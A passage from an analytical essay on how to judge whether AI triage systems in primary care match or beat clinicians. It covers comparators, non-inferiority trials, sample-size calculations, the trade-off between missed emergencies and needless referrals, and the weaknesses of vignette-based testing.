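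The nurses under-triaged about half as often as the GPs and over-triaged about twice as often. They also took longer per call (4 minutes 44 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 57 seconds). The study compares two ways of organising triage, so it doesn't show that nurses are safer than GPs. The nurses had software, an hourly wage and regular audits, while the GPs earned a fee for each service. Despite the masking, the assessors rated triagers from their own profession slightly more favourably. No nurses sat on the panel, so the researchers adjusted their comparisons for this.

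The review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* summarises two further studies, one of nurses in GP cooperatives and one of Belgian telephone operators.

| Who triaged | Judged by | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English clinicians, mostly nurses (Sexton and colleagues) | Urgency on arrival at emergency department | 16.4% of very urgent patients | – |
| English call handlers with a script (same study) | Same | 5.3% of the same patients | – |
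| Danish GPs (Graversen and colleagues) | Physician listening to the recording | 7.3% of calls | 4.3% of calls |
| Danish nurses with software (same study) | Same | 3.7% of calls | 9.1% of calls |
| Danish doctors of other specialties (same study) | Same | 6.1% of calls | 8.2% of calls |
| Nurses in GP cooperatives (*Triage Errors*) | Correct urgency level | 19% of patients | – |
| Belgian operators (same review) | Physicians' decision | 12% | 17% |

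These rates can't be compared directly, because the English ones count misses among very urgent patients and the Danish ones count them among all calls, most of which were never at risk of a dangerous miss. The same review cites an overall safety figure of 97% for out-of-hours telephone triage, falling to 89% for patients with high urgency and 46% in high-risk groups. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* gives accuracy figures for telephone triage ranging from 49% to 98%. A developer free to choose any published figure as the comparator could make almost any system look adequate. The clinicians' rate and the system's rate therefore have to be measured on the same patients, against the same reference standard.

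When patients would otherwise decide alone what care they need, the AI should be compared with their own judgement. The systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) found that laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases, LLMs in 58% to 76% and symptom checkers in 12% to 90%. The ranges come from different studies with different cases, so they give only a rough idea of which is more accurate.

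The comparator can also be a whole service. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 website on ten vignettes. The website's one error was to tell a patient with acute glaucoma to expect a call from a nurse instead of sending them to an emergency department. The website missed an emergency, but the nurse might well have caught it, after a delay that could have caused some loss of sight. Only a study that follows patients through to treatment can show whether it is fairer to judge the website alone or as part of NHS 111.

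### Agreement with a clinician is not accuracy

Many studies report how often the AI and a clinician agree without determining who is right. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* tested Visiba Triage, an AI tool, on 649 British patients who asked for a same-day appointment in the first half of 2024. The tool and the GPs chose the same urgency level, out of eight, for 83.7% of patients. When they differed, the tool usually chose the more urgent level.

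Agreement of 83.7% between the tool and the GPs doesn't show which was right when they differed. The figure would be the same if the GPs were always right and the tool was right 83.7% of the time, or the reverse. It also doesn't reveal the cases in which both made the same mistake, which would do the most harm if the GP stopped checking. A tool that is better than GPs will score lower on agreement the more of their errors it corrects.

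The study also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the observed agreement of 83.7%, this implies a chance agreement of about 47%, since (0.837 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.69. If the ratings had spread evenly over eight levels, chance agreement would be only 12.5%. Most patients must therefore have fallen into one or two levels, which makes matching the GP much easier than "eight urgency levels" suggests. The result is still far better than that of eTriage, an older self-triage system in two British emergency departments, for which Brown cites a weighted kappa of 0.14 between the system and nurses.

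K Health, an American company that runs a virtual primary care practice, has compared its AI with clinicians. The software interviews the patient and lists up to five possible diagnoses. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Achieves High Diagnostic Accuracy in Virtual Primary Care Setting* reports that, across 102,059 visits, clinicians chose the AI's first suggestion 60.9% of the time and one of its suggestions 84.2% of the time.

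The clinicians read the AI's list before making their own diagnosis, so incorporation bias may account for some of the agreement, however large the sample. The researchers also sent some cases to adjudicators who didn't know the source of each diagnosis. Whenever the adjudicators reached a consensus, their diagnosis was on the AI's list. This is evidence in the AI's favour, but they reached a consensus in only 58.2% of those cases. All of these figures concern diagnosis, so they don't show whether K Health's software would have sent the right patients to hospital.

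### Microsoft's win over doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* between doctors and its AI system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The system has a language model play several doctors who question the patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. The main test used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the diagnosis in 83% of them. Doctors found it in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

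The lead over doctors was thus 61, 47 or 33 points, depending on whether the doctors could look things up and how unusual the patients were. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who typed questions to a program that revealed findings only on request. The team barred search engines because the cases and their answers were online. This was sensible, but it left the doctors without the guidelines, colleagues and records they would use at work. The doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

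The journal's cases are also a poor match for general practice. The journal chooses difficult, instructive cases, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a benign condition. They therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none. In primary care, that error could send many people with colds and strained backs to hospital clinics.

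A GP's task in such a case is different too. A GP has to suspect cancer and refer the patient to a specialist, who works out exactly what it is. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare the AI with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The *Science* comparison was again with individual doctors, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also notes the absence of specialists. For triage, the relevant comparison would be whether the GP and the AI each recognised in time that the patient needed referral.

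Working in text suits an AI better than a doctor. Clinicians normally also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) notes about another study, in which an AI working only from text outperformed doctors. This matters less in online triage, where the human triager often also has only the patient's typed message.

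The AI was still right far more often than the doctors, even on the typical emergency cases, where the gap was smallest. Much of that lead comes from the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt. Lack of medical knowledge is therefore unlikely to stop a current model from triaging well. The open question is how well it does with ordinary patients, most of whom have nothing serious.

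### What "as good as" means in a trial

Subtract the clinicians' rate of missed urgent cases from the AI's, so that a positive difference means the AI is worse. A trial gives an estimate of this difference and a 95% confidence interval around it. Three claims are possible:

- Superiority: the whole interval is below zero, so the AI misses fewer.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, so the two rates are close in both directions.
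- Non-inferiority: the upper end of the interval is below the margin, so the AI is at worst slightly worse.

Non-inferiority is the natural test for missed emergencies, because missing fewer than clinicians do is no reason to reject a triage system. Over-triage needs a separate limit, because a system that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies and so pass that test.

"No significant difference" means only that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and a very wide interval nearly always does. In Graversen and colleagues' study, under-triage was 7.3% for GPs and 6.1% for doctors of other specialties, which the researchers describe as a similar risk. A simple calculation from those rates gives an interval from 4.5 points in the other doctors' favour to 2.1 points against them. With a margin of 2 points, the other doctors would narrowly fail a non-inferiority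 test against GPs, and they would fail the other two tests as well. A smaller study would have been even more likely to find "no difference", so accepting that finding as proof would give developers a reason to recruit fewer patients.

An AI can also be significantly worse than clinicians and still be non-inferior. With a 2-percentage-point margin, this would happen if a very large trial found that the AI misses between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points more urgent cases than clinicians do.

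If clinicians miss 5% of urgent cases, a two-point margin would allow a system to miss 7%, which is 40% more. If 1% of England's 8.3 million online requests in October 2025 were urgent, a two-point increase in the miss rate would mean about 1,660 more missed urgent cases that month. The increases can also accumulate across versions. If each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last one, two updates could take the miss rate from 5% to 9% without any version failing its test. Comparing every version with the original clinicians' rate prevents this.

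### How many patients a comparison needs

Suppose that clinicians and the AI both truly miss 5% of urgent cases and that the margin is 2 points. To pass, the estimated difference plus 1.96 standard errors must be below 2 points. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.) The estimated difference will vary around zero, so an 80% chance of passing requires another 0.84 standard errors of room. The 2-point margin must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors wide.

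With n urgent cases in each arm, the squared standard error is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,860 urgent cases per arm.

If 1% of patients are urgent, that is some 186,000 patients per arm. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number. The AI's true miss rate matters even more:

| AI's true miss rate (clinicians miss 5%) | Urgent cases per arm | Patients per arm if 1% are urgent |
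|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 750 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 1,860 | 186,000 |
| 6% | 8,160 | 816,000 |

A developer who is confident that the system is better than the clinician can plan a smaller non-inferiority trial, but the trial would need to be very large if the system is slightly worse, even if it is within the margin.

Most studies in the field are far smaller than this. Graversen and colleagues calculated that they needed 435 calls per group to detect a 5-point difference in under-triage among all calls. But a national service could reach these numbers. NHS 111 triages more than 50,000 calls a day, so it would see 372,000 patients in about a week. Finding out which of them were urgent would be harder, but Sexton and colleagues did something similar by linking existing records.

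Having the AI and the clinician judge the same patients, with the AI running silently, also reduces the number of urgent cases needed, because each case counts for both. If their errors are unrelated, the study needs 1,860 urgent cases instead of 3,720. If half of the cases each one misses are also missed by the other, it needs about 980, because only disagreements affect the difference between them. However, every patient gets the clinician's decision, so this design cannot show what happens to patients who get the AI's.

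### When a study finds no misses

Developers sometimes report that their system missed no emergencies. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n urgent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so this largest miss rate is about 3/n.

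By the rule of three, no misses in 100 urgent cases still allow a miss rate as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. The rule gives a one-sided limit, while the two-sided 95% interval that Verily used is stricter, with an upper limit of about 3.7/n for n cases.

ChatGPT and Gemini each caught all five emergencies in Brown's test, while the NHS 111 website caught four. The approximation is too rough for so few cases, but by the exact formula each chatbot could still miss up to 45% of emergencies. The study is too small to show that they are better than the website. In the Visiba study, GPs found no emergencies among the patients the tool had called non-urgent. If 4% of the 649 patients were emergencies, that would be 26 people, and the tool could still be calling about 11% of emergencies non-urgent.

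Test cases written from templates are unlikely to be independent, so a hundred versions of the same heart attack provide much less evidence than a hundred different emergencies.

### Whether matching clinicians is enough

Even with a perfect trial, people would disagree about how good the AI has to be. One side argues that matching present care is enough. Clinicians miss emergencies too, including about one in six of the very urgent patients they assessed by telephone in England. If the AI misses no more, patients are no worse off, and staff have time for other work. Requiring the AI to be better means keeping a service that is no safer while researchers gather more evidence. That evidence is expensive because it requires a much larger trial. If the AI misses 4% of urgent cases and clinicians miss 5%, a trial needs about 750 urgent cases per arm to show non-inferiority with a 2-point margin,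 and about 6,700 per arm to show superiority.

The other side asks for more because one system's errors repeat across every practice that uses it. A nurse who doesn't recognise an unusual presentation of sepsis endangers that nurse's callers, but an AI that doesn't recognise it endangers callers at every practice. An update could also introduce a new error overnight. A trial might not reveal such errors because it would include too few of the relevant cases. If the presentation makes up one in a thousand urgent cases, a trial with 1,860 urgent cases per arm would include about two in each arm.

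Supporters of the lower bar can reply that repeating the same error doesn't in itself increase the number of misses. Five per cent of 100,000 urgent cases is 5,000, whether one system or a thousand nurses make the errors. Existing services have shared errors too, since NHS 111's call handlers all follow one script. A shared error is also easier to find and fix. One change to the software can correct it in every practice, but there is no quick way to correct 253 clinicians whose odds of under-triage vary sixteenfold.

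That reply works for a single decision but is weaker for a whole illness. Patients who feel worse often call again, and a second nurse may notice what the first one missed. If each nurse independently misses 5% of cases, both miss the same patient only 0.25% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because some cases are hard for everyone. But the same AI, given the same symptoms, is likely to repeat its mistake, so the chance of a double miss could stay near 5%. Two triage services with the same error rate per call can therefore leave very different numbers of patients untreated. Being able to correct an error easily also helps only if someone discovers it, and a service that has removed its clinicians has fewer people who would.

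The case for requiring the AI to outperform clinicians is therefore strong if the test counts single decisions, but weaker if it compares whole services by following each patient through repeat calls until the illness is over. The AI's miss rate would then include errors it repeated when a patient called back. Matching the clinicians' miss rate on such a test would be a reasonable bar for the average patient, but the AI would still need separate tests on rare, dangerous conditions, with enough cases of each to reveal a weakness that the average would hide.

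## Weighing missed emergencies against needless referrals

A system can miss more emergencies than clinicians do and still be the better choice if it sends far fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. This depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. An accuracy figure doesn't reflect that difference because it counts every error equally.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of them describing emergencies, to three chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 did best, giving clinically acceptable answers to 88% of all questions and under-triaging 4.7%. But it under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's 8% is four of 50 questions, so its true rate could be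 anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

Separate rates for under-triage and over-triage still combine errors of different sizes. Of the 40 cases that Verily's assistant over-triaged, it sent 17 to immediate care. In the other 23, it recommended a routine appointment to someone who could have stayed at home, a much less wasteful error.

### Errors of diagnosis and errors of urgency

A system that mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a heart attack can still be right to send an ambulance. Getting the diagnosis right but the urgency wrong is more dangerous. If a system correctly suspects a twisted testicle but books an appointment for next week, the patient will probably lose the testicle. Xiao and colleagues scored medical accuracy and safety separately, so an answer could explain a condition well and still fail on urgency.

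A wrong diagnosis can do harm even when the urgency level is right. It may send the patient to the wrong clinic, or stay in the record and discourage the next doctor from looking further. Few patients with early symptoms of cancer need an ambulance, for example, but a delay of months can matter a great deal. A product that gives both a diagnosis and an urgency level therefore needs a test of each.

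### The harm from a missed case

Under-triage delays treatment. Some patients get worse at home and call again hours later, while others wait longer than they would have without advice because the system reassured them. The harm depends on the condition. In a paper on how changing risk thresholds affects the number of people eligible for urgent cancer investigation, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) cite a model of two-month delays in diagnosis, which estimated a loss in one-year survival of 1.4–5.0% for breast cancer and 9.1–11.6% for bladder cancer, depending on the patient's age.

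*Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites earlier research on patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team. Of those who didn't get one, 30% died, compared with 21% of those who did. The two groups may have differed in other ways. In the German study, few patients were under-triaged, and none of them died.

*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence from general practice. Pairs of GPs reviewed the records of 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices. They agreed that the practice had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 (4.3%). In 33 of these, at least one reviewer rated the resulting harm as moderate or severe. At these rates, England's 340 million consultations a year would include up to 15 million missed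 opportunities, up to 6 million of them with such harm.

Those totals are uncertain. The reviewers considered only 32 of the 89 cases likely or certain, and when they worked independently, they agreed on just 35 of the 207 consultations that at least one of them flagged. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues also cite a study that found 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients per year, about 60% of them due to diagnostic error. In a country of about 57 million people, that is about 12,000 cases of harm from diagnostic error a year. The 6 million total is several hundred times higher. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of harm, since the GPs' review counted prolonged distress that led to unnecessary sick leave as "moderate" harm.

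All the consultations were face to face, and the main problem was usually in the history, the examination or the choice of tests, so most of these errors were not triage errors either. The study shows that diagnostic error in general practice is common and sometimes serious, but it can't show how much harm results from each emergency that a triage system misses. Incident reports can't show this either. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* describes 2,191 reported incidents in England and Wales, of which 30% were harmful and 12 involved a death, but these incidents came from every kind of care and included only what staff chose to report.

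There is almost no evidence on AI triage itself. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies of such tools with real primary care patients. All four tested rule-based tools, and none assessed adverse events.

### The harm from a needless referral

An over-triaged patient loses time, may be frightened, and may have tests or treatment that carry risks. Over-triage also uses staff time and an appointment or bed that another patient might have needed more.

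These harms arise only if the patient follows the advice. In a Dutch study in Alamoudi and colleagues' review, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow it, though the study's comparison with nurses identified only ten over-triaged patients. In an American study, 53% of patients whom a COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Over-triage does less harm when patients ignore cautious advice, but some of those patients will have real emergencies.

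### When to escalate

Let p be the probability that a patient has an urgent condition. Let C_under be the cost of failing to escalate an urgent case, and C_over the cost of escalating a case that is not urgent. Not escalating has an average cost of p × C_under, and escalating has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Escalation is therefore the better choice when p × C_under is greater than (1 − p) × C_over, which rearranges to

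p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a missed emergency counts 100 times as much as a needless referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/101 probability of an emergency, or about 1%. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the threshold is about 0.1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either error.

The rule needs the individual patient's probability, which can be far from the group average. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give the example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Women with an abnormal result have an average risk of 9%, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of about 1%. For a slightly raised result of 38, the risk is 0.6% at age 45 and 3.1% at age 70. With a threshold of 1%, a GP would refer only the older woman.

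To apply the rule, an AI system would need well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in 100 of the patients it rates at 1% are urgent. Many systems give only an urgency level, but this still implies a threshold, and so a weight on missed emergencies, even if the developers never chose one.

A triage system with several urgency levels needs a separate threshold for each step up. Nicholson and colleagues argue that a cheap and nearly harmless test justifies a lower threshold than an endoscopy does. By the same reasoning, a system should require a lower probability of serious illness to offer a nurse's phone call than to send an ambulance.

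### An illustrative comparison

Suppose 200,000 patients contact a service and 1% of them, or 2,000, are urgent. System A has the error rates of Verily's assistant, missing 6.9% of urgent cases and over-triaging 11% of the rest. Clinicians miss 5% of urgent cases and over-triage 20% of the rest, which are rates invented for this example.

| | Missed urgent cases | Needless escalations |
|---|---:|---:|
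| System A | 138 | 21,780 |
| Clinicians | 100 | 39,600 |
| Difference | 38 more with A | 17,820 fewer with A |

A avoids about 469 needless escalations for each additional miss (17,820 / 38), so it is preferable only if one miss counts for less than that. If one miss counts for 100 needless escalations, A is clearly preferable, even though its miss rate is 38% higher than the clinicians' and Verily's assistant failed to meet its developer's own limit for missed urgent cases.

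The same comparison can be expressed as net benefit, which is urgent cases found − (needless escalations ÷ weight). At a weight of 100, A scores 1,862 − 217.8, or about 1,644, and the clinicians score 1,900 − 396 = 1,504. Choosing A is therefore equivalent to finding about 140 more emergencies with no additional needless escalations.

The answer changes with the share of patients who are urgent:

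| Share urgent | Extra misses with A | Needless escalations avoided | A is preferable if a miss counts for less than |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 17,982 | 4,732 |
| 1% | 38 | 17,820 | 469 |
| 5% | 190 | 17,100 | 90 |
| 10% | 380 | 16,200 | 43 |
| 50% | 1,900 | 9,000 | 5 |

If a missed emergency counts as much as 100 needless escalations, A is the better choice when fewer than about 4.5% of patients are urgent, and the clinicians are better above that. The same software could therefore suit a general enquiry line but not a line that takes only chest pain. About half of the cases in Verily's test were urgent. Weighing the raw error counts from such a test means using the bottom row of the table, where A is better only if a miss counts for less than five needless escalations.

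The result also depends heavily on the miss rate, which Verily's study estimated at between 4.6% and 9.8%. At 9.8%, the break-even weight in the 1% example falls from 469 to about 186. At 4.6%, A is better than the clinicians on both counts, so no weight is needed. The example ignores patients who need a routine appointment but are told to look after themselves, an error that Verily's assistant made in 18.4% of non-urgent cases.

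### How health services have set the weight

Trauma services usually set separate limits for missed cases (under-triage) and needless referrals (over-triage) instead of weighting one against the other. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that takes all injured patients keeps under-triage within either the American surgeons' 5% limit or the Dutch 10% limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, tested 22 sets of rules for deciding which injured patients an English ambulance should take to a specialist centre. Even the most sensitive set missed 28% of major trauma cases and over-triaged 24% of the other patients.

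A pair of limits also doesn't show whether a particular change to the rules is worthwhile. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*, the Swiss study, considers two such changes. Calling the trauma team only for patients with a much lower level of consciousness would have avoided 28 needless alarms and caused 9 more misses, or about 3 alarms avoided per miss. No longer calling it automatically for everyone in a car or truck crash would have avoided 257 alarms and caused 8 more misses, or about 32 per miss. A hospital that considered one miss as bad as 10 needless alarms would make only the second change, and one that considered it as bad as 100 would make neither.

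Some other services have set a weight, or a threshold that implies one:

| Decision | Limit | Implied weight of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency triage of children | At most nine over-triaged per extra urgent child found | 9 | 10% |
| Urgent cancer referral in England before 2015 | 5% risk of cancer | 19 | 5% |
| Urgent cancer referral in England since 2015 | 3% risk of cancer | 32 | 3% |

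*Improving the prioritization of children at the emergency department* reports that its researchers set the limit for children by consensus, and notes that it may be too high for some hospitals. The cancer thresholds come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines. Nicholson and colleagues report that NICE chose 3% by clinical consensus, balancing earlier diagnosis against overloaded services and needless anxiety.

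These weights are all far below 469, so a service that adopted any of them would choose System A in the 1% example. But they may not apply to triage by an app. If an emergency department underestimates how urgent a child's case is, the child is still in the building, where a nurse may notice a change. An adult told by an app to stay at home may have nobody watching.

Giving missed cases more weight can also add few referrals or very many, depending on how many patients are near the threshold. Moore and colleagues estimated how many people aged 40 or over would qualify for urgent cancer investigation in England. Lowering the risk threshold from 3% to 2% would increase the number by 8%, while lowering it to 1% would increase it by 136%. For cancers of the stomach and oesophagus, the number in their sample would rise from 211 to 5,044. GPs have no simple test to narrow that group down, so the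 extra patients would all need endoscopy, a service already under strain.

Health economists weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals using what a health service will pay for better health. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) modelled nine sets of trauma rules for England. It measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how healthy they are. NICE usually accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The most cost-effective set of rules at £20,000 per QALY caught 28.4% of severe injuries at first assessment, while the most cost-effective set at £30,000 caught 87.5%.

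Raising sensitivity from 87.5% to 90.4% would have cost £35,791 per QALY, because it would have sent about 22 patients with less severe injuries to specialist centres for each additional severe case. This result depends on the assumption that only the severely injured benefit from specialist care. If moderately injured patients gained even a quarter as much, the best rules at £30,000 per QALY would send nearly everyone. In economic models like this one, assumptions about who benefits can matter more than the accuracy of the rules.

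Patients seem to put a high weight on misses. In *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, an Australian interview study, participants wanted tests even for low-risk symptoms, and few worried about the risks of investigation. A larger experiment, *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, asked 3,013 people to choose between ways of investigating symptoms. Waiting time and cost influenced them most, and they were more inclined to decline testing when the risk of cancer was 1% or less. The researchers did not show participants the numerical risk, so their choices can't be converted into a weight for misses. The options covered only the participant's own wait, travel and costs, not any delay their test might cause for someone else.

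### Whether a cautious system is a safe one

Developers can make a system more cautious by lowering its threshold for referral. There is a good argument for doing this, because a clinician will see an over-triaged patient and can correct the mistake, while a patient wrongly sent home may not get a second assessment until they are much sicker.

Taken to its limit, the argument would imply sending everyone to hospital. In the 1% example, that would prevent the clinicians' 100 misses but add 158,400 needless escalations, or 1,584 for each miss prevented. Few people would call such a service safe, because emergencies would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

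Over-triage can therefore harm patients other than the one over-triaged. The researchers who set the limit of nine children write that over-triage has no direct effect on a patient's health, but that too much of it makes truly urgent patients wait longer. They did not measure that effect. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a study of trauma triage rules, reports that London and several other British ambulance services revised their rules during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and still used the new rules afterwards. This suggests that the services were satisfied, but it is not evidence that fewer patients came to harm.

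In the example, the more cautious clinicians prevent 38 misses and make 17,820 more needless escalations, or about 469 for each miss prevented. This ratio offers a way to test the objection without comparing deaths with inconvenience. If more than one in 469 of those escalations delays another urgent patient as harmfully as a miss would, the clinicians' caution harms more urgent patients than it protects. The rate might be close to zero in a quiet department, but one in 469 is plausible in a department where ambulances are queuing outside.

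A study that follows only the patients the system triaged would miss part of this harm, because some of it falls on emergency department patients who never used the system. Researchers would also have to record those patients' waiting times and outcomes.

A needless referral also does more harm when the hospital is busy, so a referral threshold that is right in June may be too low in January. A service could raise the threshold when hospitals are full, but then patients with identical symptoms would get different advice on different days. Practices already do something like this when they run out of appointments. In software it would be an explicit rule, and someone would have to defend it to patients who were told to stay at home.

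## What written and simulated cases can and cannot show

Weighing missed emergencies against needless referrals requires error rates, and many of the published rates for AI triage come from invented patients. The fourth premise of the argument for replacement is that these results carry over to real patients. Whether they do depends heavily on how the testers wrote the cases and asked the questions.

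### Where the cases come from

Clinicians who write vignettes can change one detail at a time to see whether the advice changes. But an author knows the answer while writing and tends to include clues that give it away. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested five language models on a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The patient had gone three days without insulin and had vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath. Every model classified it as an emergency in every trial. Early DKA, when the patient may be only thirsty and slightly sick, is much harder to recognise.

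When test cases are public, a language model may also have been trained on them and their answers. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that reused the same public set of 45 vignettes from 2015.

LLMs can write hundreds of new cases, but these too are usually written to fit an answer chosen in advance. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote 112 psychiatric cases, each to fit one of four urgency levels. Another model turned each case into a message from the patient or a relative, with instructions to include every fact needed to reach that level. The typical message was 564 words long. The chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of the emergencies, which is encouraging, but few people in a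 psychiatric crisis would write such a complete account. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, at least three-quarters of the raters agreed on the urgency level for only 62 of the 112.

Software can also play the patient and answer questions, as it did in Verily's study. Trained actors can do the same job, but they are expensive and, like the software, work from a script someone else wrote. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with actors in which an AI drew out symptoms in about as much detail as clinicians did.

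Recorded consultations preserve what real patients said. Ilicki and colleagues mention a study that built vignettes from calls to NHS Direct, the forerunner of NHS 111. But a recording contains only the answers to the questions the nurse asked, so an AI that would have asked something else gets no reply. An AI that reads the nurse's question about a stiff neck also learns what the nurse suspected. Hospital records have a different drawback as a test of primary care, because they include only patients who went to hospital. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested several LLMs on the records of 39,375 such patients.

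A tidy vignette also leaves out part of the triage. A patient on the telephone may start with a bad night's sleep and mention chest pain third. Someone has to work out which complaint matters, when it began and whether it is getting worse, but the vignette's writer has already done this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make this criticism of vignettes in which the "patient" counts inhaler doses and lists blood results with their reference ranges. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, points out that the right response to a vaguer message may be to ask a question. A test that requires an immediate answer can't give credit for asking.

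### Cases built from past mistakes

Swedish healthcare providers must report any event that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. Ilicki and colleagues collected 146 reports about triage and health advice from 2010 to 2021 and turned 69 of them into vignettes. Seven physicians entered each vignette into a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions use. The checker gave the right urgency level in 91% of trials and a safe level (the right one or higher) in 94%.

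This test is a strong argument for using real incidents, because each vignette describes a patient whom the existing service had triaged wrongly, so nobody had to guess what a difficult case looks like. The test also found faults specific enough to fix. All 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes. In two, the checker had gaps in its medical content and never asked a question it needed to ask. The other two described children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be the first sign of type 1 diabetes. Under the national protocol, a clinician should see such a child within a few hours. The developers had deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs, a decision that paediatricians can now examine.

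The 94% is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The published confidence interval, 91–96%, was calculated as if the 390 trials were separate cases, although seven people were entering the same vignettes. Counting vignettes instead gives four under-triaged out of 64, and a safety interval of about 85% to 98%. The researchers, some of whom worked for the developer, had also removed cases with extremely atypical symptoms because the protocol could not have caught them. They dropped 93 further trials, mostly because the physicians had added or omitted symptoms. Restoring those trials would barely change the result (93% accuracy and 95% safety), but it is striking how often doctors copying from a written case entered something else.

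The study also doesn't show that the checker is better than the nurses on Sweden's telephone helpline. It used cases that the helpline had got wrong, so the helpline would score close to zero on them. Suppose nurses miss 5% of urgent cases and a checker misses 10%, independently of each other. The checker would still catch 90% of the cases the nurses missed, despite being twice as likely to miss an urgent case. A fair comparison would also need cases that the nurses got right.

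The checker also had a scoring advantage, because its rules come from the protocol used to set the right answers. Ilicki and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims in which the main errors on the helpline were failing to follow that protocol and failing to listen to the caller. Software that always follows the protocol should do well on such cases, which is a real benefit but a narrower one than the headline figures suggest.

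### Too many emergencies

The cases came from serious incidents, so most were urgent. Of the 390 trials, 294 called for immediate assessment and none for self-care. A checker that told everyone to seek care immediately would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety, and the real checker's safety score was lower than that.

Testers often include extra emergencies, because a realistic mix of cases would contain hardly any. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes in August 2026. Half of the vignettes were emergencies. The models chose the correct triage level out of three 89% of the time and recognised 93–100% of the emergencies, depending on the model. Cai and colleagues report that the best model in Nedos and colleagues' study of hospital records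 was right about 62% of the time. The two tasks differ in other ways, but part of the gap is probably because the vignettes were complete and consistently written.

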